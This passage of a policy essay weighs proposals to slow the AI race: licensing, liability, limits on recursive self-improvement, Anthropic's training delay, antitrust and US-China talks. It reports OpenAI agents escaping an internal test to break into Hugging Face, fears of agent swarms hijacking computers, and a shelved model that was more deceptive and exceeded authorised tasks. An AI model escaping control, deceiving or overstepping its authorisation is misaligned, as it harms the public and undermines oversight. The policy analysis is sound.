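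Aguirre wants companies to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it, and again before they release it. A release licence would make speed less valuable, because a company that finishes first but fails the review cannot sell its product. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, though, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. It also would not stop a lab from using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. A development licence would cover both cases and give each lab some assurance that the others had stopped too. But the regulator would have to judge a system that did not exist yet, presumably from the developer's plans and the behaviour of earlier models.

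Liability makes racing more expensive, but only for a company that thinks it may cause harm. Suppose a lab in the two-lab example owes 10 if its racing leads to a catastrophe. If it puts the chance of that at 10%, its expected cost is 1, the penalty in the earlier table, and it does better to pause. At 2%, the expected cost is only 0.2, and it does better to race. So liability has the least effect on the most complacent lab, which is also the most likely to keep the others racing. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to sue.

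Criminal liability for executives does not depend on what a company can pay. It also changes the outcome of Tegmark's tobacco example, because shareholders can replace a chief executive who refuses to race, but the next one would face the same risk of prison. Companies already face some civil liability. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

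The third demand is a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. This would reduce the reward for winning the race. If AI systems can improve their successors, a lead of a few months may grow until nobody can catch up, which gives a lab a strong reason to take risks to be first. Without recursive self-improvement, a lab that pauses has less to lose. In the two-lab example, cutting the payoff for racing alone from 4 to just under 3 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even if there were no chance of catastrophe.

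This halt would be hard to define and to check. AI systems already help build their successors, and FLI cites a securities filing in which Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code. A government would have to decide how much of this to allow, and checking would be hard because the work takes place inside the companies. Four days after Aguirre's statement, FLI's director of policy, Brakel (2026), was a little more cautious in *We must pressure AI companies*. He asked countries to press companies to "limit" recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. He also wanted countries to invest in hardware verification, which would let China and the United States each check that the other was keeping to a future deal.

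Aguirre's last demand is that countries bar from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A government can't easily license a foreign lab's research, but it can stop the lab from selling to its citizens. This would also keep companies that comply from losing customers at home to foreign rivals that don't. The United States or the European Union could put far more pressure on a lab than a small country could, because losing a larger market hurts more. Exclusion would do little against a company that lets anyone download its models, or one that expects a superintelligence to be worth more than access to any market.

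### From Sanders to Bannon

On September 15, 2026, FLI brought Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to the same stage in Washington for its Pro-Human Assembly. Both wanted tougher rules on AI and attacked the technology industry's power. But they disagreed about China, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, and was about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home.

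This is a disagreement about which race the two countries are in. If it is a suicide race, each needs the other to stop, and a treaty is the obvious way to arrange that. Cutting off a rival's chips makes more sense if a country hopes to win an arms race, though it could also buy time. FLI's call for verification technology is closer to Sanders's position. The Pro-Human AI Declaration does not mention China, which probably made it easier for Bannon to sign.

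Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators from both parties the day after the assembly. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Tegmark, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

In its campaign statements, FLI now tends to write of a "race to replace" people, a phrase that puts the blame on companies. It still refers to Moloch on its podcast. Tom Cozens was the guest on *Visualizing Moloch*, a September 29 episode about a short film on the AI race.

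FLI saw the US midterm elections in November as a victory, and its head of US policy titled his statement *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, which also wants AI regulation, was more cautious. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted that a political action committee supporting candidates who back AI regulation had won all six races it spent money on, but they thought it unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, such as the cost of living.

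### Would licensing help the companies it is meant to restrain?

Large AI companies have themselves sometimes asked for licensing. Sam Altman proposed it to the US Senate in May 2023, which made some critics suspicious. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told The Verge that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise", after which companies would carry on without real liability.

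James O'Sullivan made a broader objection in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 Noema essay, arguing that talk of superintelligence serves the companies building AI. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) also distrusts the proposed remedies. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, he thinks extinction by AI is about as improbable as a planet-killing asteroid, and calls estimates of its probability "vibes with a percent sign". He worries more about cheap AI-assisted hacking of old infrastructure, and about a few companies using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. He adds that the people who build AI in the San Francisco Bay Area and those who evaluate it know one another so well that oversight by them would be "independent in name only".

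Licensing could plausibly entrench the large labs even if nobody intends it to. Much of the cost of getting a licence would be the same for a small company as for a large one, so it would burden a start-up more. Regulators would also need technical expertise, and the large labs employ many of the people who have it.

FLI shares some of this suspicion. Tegmark warned about regulatory capture before the pause letter, and in November 2026 he and Aguirre signed a statement calling for curbs on Anthropic's political influence. FLI accuses the company of refusing to back a California safety bill until lawmakers had removed key provisions. The Pro-Human AI Declaration includes principles against AI monopolies and against companies having "undue influence over rules that govern them", but these principles don't explain how to prevent either.

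FLI's actual proposals do more to meet the objection. A tiered regime could leave small developers largely alone. Liability, which Myers West feared would be missing, would apply whether or not a company had a licence. Brakel insisted that governments must not give AI companies a "liability shield" in return for inspections. Neither measure deals with Duncan's point about who would staff the regulator.

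The rest of the dispute depends on how dangerous AI is. If Duncan is right about the risk of extinction, strict licensing would reduce competition for very little benefit. If Tegmark is right, some entrenchment would be worth accepting, and a joint pause would be easier to enforce on a few licensed companies than on many.

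## Can companies or countries slow down without binding rules?

FLI wants binding rules because it believes neither companies nor countries will leave the race without them. Events in autumn 2026 tested that belief, starting on September 12, when the head of a frontier lab asked the whole industry to slow down.

### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, behaving no better than OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

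His plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab gives outside evaluators employee-level access to check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the other labs. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders this. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

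None of this amounts to a pause, and Amodei thinks the 2023 pause letter "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work on current models, which are much more informative, could greatly reduce the risk. His objection addresses only part of the letter. FLI also wanted time to set up regulators, audits and the tracking of computing power, and that work could begin without dangerous models.

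Staff at the labs had already described the problem much as Tegmark does. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The statement is better evidence than Tegmark's reports of private conversations because the employees put their names to it.

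Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026) recounts that Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis was more cautious, saying that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). This was a promising start if the labs were in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if it is sure the others will.

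President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within days. At his resort in Ireland, he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On September 14, he called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

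FLI was not persuaded either. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but said the situation required practical solutions, meaning FLI's four demands. In a November FLI statement, Tegmark accused Anthropic's executives of having "two faces" because they warned the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. Aguirre said in the same statement that Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for a law requiring its competitors to do the same.

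The first half of that demand is hard to reconcile with the claim that no company can stop alone. FLI could answer that a company that believes it may cause human extinction should stop whatever the consequences, but that answer assumes that Anthropic could stop alone.

### How much did the labs slow down?

Twelve days after FLI's statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment work. No security incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

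Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

This is the clearest case so far of a lab slowing down by choice, and it counts against the claim that no lab can. The two-lab example allows only pausing or racing, but a real lab can slow down without pausing. A lab with a three-month lead can give up six weeks and still be ahead, though competition limits how much it can slow down.

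The waiting period gives a rough idea of that limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and optimistically supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. These totals overstate the delay, because a lab can prepare its next training run while it waits.

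The six-week delay also looks smaller when compared with the recent acceleration in AI development. FLI cites a report by METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, as evidence that AI has nearly doubled the speed of development at Anthropic. At that rate, even a complete six-week halt would cancel only the extra progress gained in about twelve weeks, and Anthropic did not halt all its research.

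Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and Parekh reports that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Based on Tegmark's tobacco comparison, one would have expected them to fall. But one morning's price is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delay too short to matter.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how restraint might spread through a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete on safety. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account, though the Hugging Face break-in may have influenced it more than recruitment did.

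Amodei concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence of this kind but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If the best practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the safety gains don't justify the added speed.

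Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

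OpenAI gave up a product launch while its competitors were free to carry on, so a company can hold back despite commercial pressure. But OpenAI's own interests may have been enough to stop the release, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and the company had good reason to avoid another scandal. Those interests are much less likely to stop a lab from using a more capable model internally, where it can speed up research before any customer sees it. Delaying a release also doesn't by itself slow training, and OpenAI was selling a successor within about two months.

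On September 29, two weeks after his remark about a conspiracy, Trump signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have no common standard to apply.

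These commitments do not limit how fast anyone may go, but they could help a slowdown by making it verifiable. Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI company that expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Neither Pichai nor Altman made a conditional offer like this in 2023. Auditors with real access could show whether rivals had met the condition. If they had, it would be harder for a company to blame them for its own decision to continue.

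The companies' actions fit a weaker version of FLI's claim. Labs can accept inspection, hold back a product and delay by a few weeks without a law requiring it. None has yet accepted a delay long enough to risk losing its place in the race, and Anthropic dropped a promise to pause unsafe development when it revised its safety policy in February.

### The antitrust problem

Even labs that want to slow down together face an obstacle in US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to produce less. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. A joint pause by the market leaders could look like an agreement to withhold better products from customers.

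*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs even from joint safety testing and sharing information. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The suit may fail, but it shows that executives can face legal costs merely for agreeing in public.

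Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable. A lab can admit evaluators, delay its own training or shelve a model without consulting anyone, but it would risk violating antitrust law by negotiating a shared limit on the pace of development with its competitors.

The US Chamber of Commerce questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could take the form suggested by a writer for Lawfare, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. This would help with joint testing but would be less reassuring to companies planning a joint pause, which restricts competition much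 more directly.

Antitrust law is one of the things keeping the labs in the race, and Tegmark's account of Moloch leaves it out. This supports FLI's conclusion that governments must be involved, because a statute that imposed the same limit on every lab would avoid the antitrust problem. Companies that obey a law have not made a deal with one another.

### Would China take the lead?

Even if every American lab slowed down, Chinese labs might not. This is the usual objection to slowing down, and the September 2026 Brookings podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* raises it in its title. Trump holds the strong form of the objection. Amodei accepts part of it, writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

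Tegmark told Semafor in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party would not let a company build something that could overthrow it. If China's leaders fear losing control that much, a long halt would suit both the US and Chinese governments and need not favour China.

The best evidence for the objection comes from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and he concedes that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. As with companies, the United States can give up part of its lead without falling behind, but a halt that outlasts the lead needs China's cooperation, unless Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that it would slow down too.

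Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that China's first public reaction came from state media, which called the proposal an American containment strategy even though Trump thought it would help China. European governments said that halting AI was not an option. China's suspicion had some basis, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American export controls. According to Mowshowitz, he also supports three bills as ways to restrain China. Such measures may protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they make it harder to persuade China that the slowdown is not aimed at it.

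Some evidence supports Tegmark. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would race on if America slowed one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of Beijing's policy priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry. But China might race for the frontier if those constraints eased.

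Tegmark's reply is weakest where it assumes that leaders who fear losing control would accept a halt. Amodei has the same fear, and he continues to build because he thinks his company can avoid that outcome. Chinese leaders could reason the same way, especially about a project the party itself supervises. Their fear makes a deal possible, but it doesn't show that they would keep to a halt without one.

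Lifland proposes a way to test China's intentions directly. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up some of the American lead, and it would require an American government willing to pause before China does.

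### Talks in New York and Shenzhen

As world leaders gathered at the United Nations in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei then briefed the Security Council, together with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

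Supporters of the declaration commit to a principle that almost any AI company would endorse. Countries such as Finland and Norway also give up little by supporting it, because they have no frontier lab to slow down.

Trump was more willing to talk to China directly. After he hosted Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, both were still moving forward in late November.

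The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement included this military agreement.

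These talks modestly support Tegmark's view, since both governments now say they see a shared danger. An incident channel could also stop an accident from turning into a crisis. However, neither country has agreed to train a smaller model or to let the other inspect its data centres. Much like the labs in 2023, both governments acknowledge the risk but continue to race.

### Do laws escape the race?

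A binding rule has to come from a legislature, and legislators worry about competition too. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI, with significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. Companies can also try to shape a bill before it passes. FLI says experts overwhelmingly criticised a draft by Anthropic, leaked in October, for weakening the states' efforts. By the end of November, Amodei was writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agreed.

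The European Union passed a law on AI and then delayed part of it. The AI Act places duties on the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and the first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. Days before that, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The European Commission had argued that the necessary technical standards were late, but had also presented the amendment as a way to make European companies more competitive.

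Alexander described this kind of pressure when he included governments cutting taxes to attract business among his traps. It would probably be stronger for a law that limited frontier training, because a government that feared losing the AI race would have more at stake than the cost of paperwork. A law is still harder to abandon than a company's promise. The EU could change the dates only in public and with the agreement of its parliament and member states, whereas Anthropic could revise its safety policy by itself.

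The same amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning apps that create fake nude images of people. No government is racing to build such apps, and the ban began to apply on schedule on December 2, 2026.
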